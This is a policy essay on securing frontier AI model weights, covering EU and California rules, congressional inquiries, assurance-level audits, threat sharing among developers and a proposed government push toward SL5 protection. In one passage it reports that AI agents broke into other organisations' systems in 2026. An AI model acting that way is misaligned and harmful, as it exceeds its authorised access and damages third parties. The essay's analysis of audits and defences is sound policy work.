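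How well the EU can use these powers depends partly on staffing. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting expected the extra duties to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit more aggressively. A small unit could read the reports but would struggle to check many of them.

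### What governments have learned so far

Enforcement is at an early stage. The EU asked about security practices in August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. Such requests can reveal missing safeguards but don't fix them.

In the main incidents of that summer, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. Regulators did not discover these incidents, and The Next Web noted that the companies had disclosed every case themselves. The incidents involved the models' behaviour rather than stolen weights, but they suggest that regulators could also miss a theft, since a thief who only copies a file leaves no outside victim to complain.

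California's first official summary of incidents may not help much either. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will combine their details and omit names. It could also leave out any theft that didn't injure someone.

In April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect Chinese espionage and manage insiders, whether they could prevent the theft of their models, and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

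On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). He also asked what they do to prevent such access. None of the companies had responded when Reuters published the story.

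Good answers would help fill the largest gap in the evidence, which is how often attackers try to steal weights and how close they get. But a simple count could mislead. If two companies each face 100 attempts and one notices 50 while the other notices five, the company with worse monitoring will appear safer. Khanna would also need to know how each attempt was detected and how far the attacker got. As a member of the minority party, he could ask the companies for this information but couldn't force them to provide it.

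The White House has chosen voluntary promises. Alper reports that, the day before Khanna's letters, President Trump said technology leaders had agreed to adopt voluntary standards for AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord that six companies signed covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord could reveal more about the companies' security if the auditors are free to publish bad results. It does little to make competing companies delay releases by similar amounts, because a company that ignores it breaks no law.

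### Testing security without exposing it

An outside audit should let a developer prove that its defences work without publishing details that would help attackers. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security firms hired to break into their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar arrangements for safety and security at AI companies. It describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

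| Level | What auditors can see and conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems | The best of current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
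| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels measure confidence in the audit, unlike RAND's levels, which measure the strength of the defences. Even an audit at a high level could in principle find that a company's security is poor.

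A few auditors could test a developer's claim that no single employee can copy its weights. They would work at the developer's offices, on its computers and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would read the access lists, interview the engineers and compare both with the access logs. The developer could then place a dummy file of the same size beside the real weights, behind the same controls, and give the auditors an ordinary researcher's account. If they copied the dummy, they would disprove the claim without putting a real model at risk.

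The board, and perhaps a regulator, would receive the full report. The public version could state the claim, the assurance level and the result, but leave out the route the auditors took. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise documents that even the auditors shouldn't see. That would require some way to check the AI system's work, since it might miss an important detail.

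An audit result would also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change its access rules the next day. The missing Anthropic filters show how long a wrong setting can stay in place. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire when the conditions they were based on change. They would combine occasional deep reviews, automatic monitoring, and new checks after a release or a serious incident.

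Auditors need independence as well as access. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal would standardise contracts, require disclosure of financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditing and industry. A separate body, whose standards the government approves, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Even a perfect AAL-4 audit could show only that a company had told the truth as far as it knew, and the company may not know that someone has stolen its model. Auditors' failed break-in attempts are also only modest evidence of security. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Failed attempts are even weaker evidence of security against attackers with better tools than the auditors.

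Audits address the visibility problem better than the other remedies discussed here. A large customer could demand an audit before signing a contract, and rivals that agreed to accept the same delay could use audits to check that the others kept to the agreement. Neither use is possible if only the company's managers can read the audit.

### Warnings shared between rivals

Developers can also save each other money on defence by sharing what they know about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a voluntary agreement for sharing such information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

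If each of the six developers had a 30 percent chance of noticing a new distillation campaign in its first week, the chance that at least one would notice would be 88 percent. If that developer promptly warned the other five, they would get much of the benefit. Sharing warnings works best against attackers who use the same accounts, payment methods or software against several developers. It does little against someone who has bribed an employee at one company.

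Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. Companies also want to know whether the government might have to publish what they report to it. Both requests are reasonable, because lawyers who are unsure of the rules usually advise silence, and a warning that arrives a month later is of little use. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the US government has agreed to share its own information to help stop distillation.

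Sharing warnings does not show rivals how well each company protects its weights, so it can't support an agreement to slow down together. Sharing is also voluntary, so a developer may hold back its most embarrassing incidents. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

### A national effort towards SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, wants the US government to make the highest level of protection cheaper and available sooner. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies will not build it themselves because they face competition and because the harm from weak security can fall on others. For example, a foreign state could hide a flaw in a model for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime.

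Under the plan, the White House would coordinate several agencies over two to three years. The National Security Agency would help audit AI companies' software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund ways to repair or replace insecure code. Other agencies would fund safer chips, trace where parts come from, and develop staff checks that don't slow hiring too much.

The government would build the data centre in stages. It would first study whether an SL5 building is feasible and whether it could convert an existing one. It would then build small prototypes that can run models but not train large ones from scratch. These could also serve as emergency storage for a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

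The stronger argument for government help is that it can provide things companies can't buy. Money alone is a weak argument, since the largest developers are not short of it. The government has secret methods for protecting hardware, intelligence about foreign spies, and the legal authority to grant security clearances. It also has hackers who resemble the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Nevo wants them to attack important AI systems every three months using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins, which a private audit could hardly do.

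The schedule of two to three years looks optimistic. The strongest measures might take five years, according to RAND's 2024 report, and large public construction projects often run late. Nevo also gives several of the tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body. In August 2026, Khanna complained that CAISI had no permanent leader (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack of Permanent Leadership*, 2026). However, Nevo designed the steps to be useful separately, so a delay to the data centre need not hold up the software audits or the test attacks.

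### Objections to compulsory security

Security rules cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Google. California's security duty therefore applies only above a $500 million revenue threshold, and the EU code lets smaller companies give less detail. But a model's appeal to thieves doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and escape California's duty. A threshold based on what the model can do would be safer, but it would need a test that developers can't easily manipulate. The EU's threshold may cover too many models. The code's drafters had only a few providers in mind, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

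Rules can also lead companies to satisfy an inspector while real weaknesses remain. A company could keep a perfect register of its weights and still have a flaw in its login system. Brundage and colleagues take this danger seriously and want auditors to choose their own tests. Staged break-ins help most, because a successful one is hard to explain away with paperwork. It is still worth having a short compulsory list of basic measures that every developer should have anyway, such as logins that need more than a password.

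Government help may bring government control. An agency that vets researchers could exclude people for their politics or nationality, and one that owns the data centre could decide who uses the model. The state can already intervene suddenly, as it did with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. One answer is for the state to offer help without also deciding what companies may do. Companies could adopt Nevo's tools voluntarily, and private auditors could do the inspections under standards that the government approves. Neither arrangement would fully protect a company whose best model sits in a government building, so Congress would have to limit the state's access before construction began.

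Strong security may also concentrate power, since it leaves the best models with the few companies that can afford to guard them. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies defended models with downloadable weights, arguing that relying on a few closed models adds to the risk of breaches and misuse, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. But the security rules in California and the EU code apply to weights that a developer has chosen to keep private, and do not themselves forbid publishing weights. The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer when a company keeps a model secret internally. If only 20 people can use its best model, they gain a great deal of power, so the controls and audits have to apply to the chief executive as well.

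Developers' main objection to SL5 is that it would slow research. Nevo replies that the country should create the option of SL5 now and use it only when a model becomes important enough. This answers the objection to preparing, since preparation barely slows current research, but it doesn't settle when to switch the controls on.

Requiring the same measures of all domestic rivals removes much of the remaining competitive disadvantage to each of them, but they could still lose ground to foreign rivals that the law can't reach. Suppose a country's developers lead by six months, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Measures that slowed research by 10 percent would set them back 1.2 months a year. To make up for that, the measures would have to reduce the yearly chance of a theft by at least 20 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk in the examples above. Measures that slowed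 research by 1 percent would need to reduce it by only two points. If the lead were all that mattered, the law should therefore start with protections that barely interrupt research. The harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else would also justify protections that slow research more.
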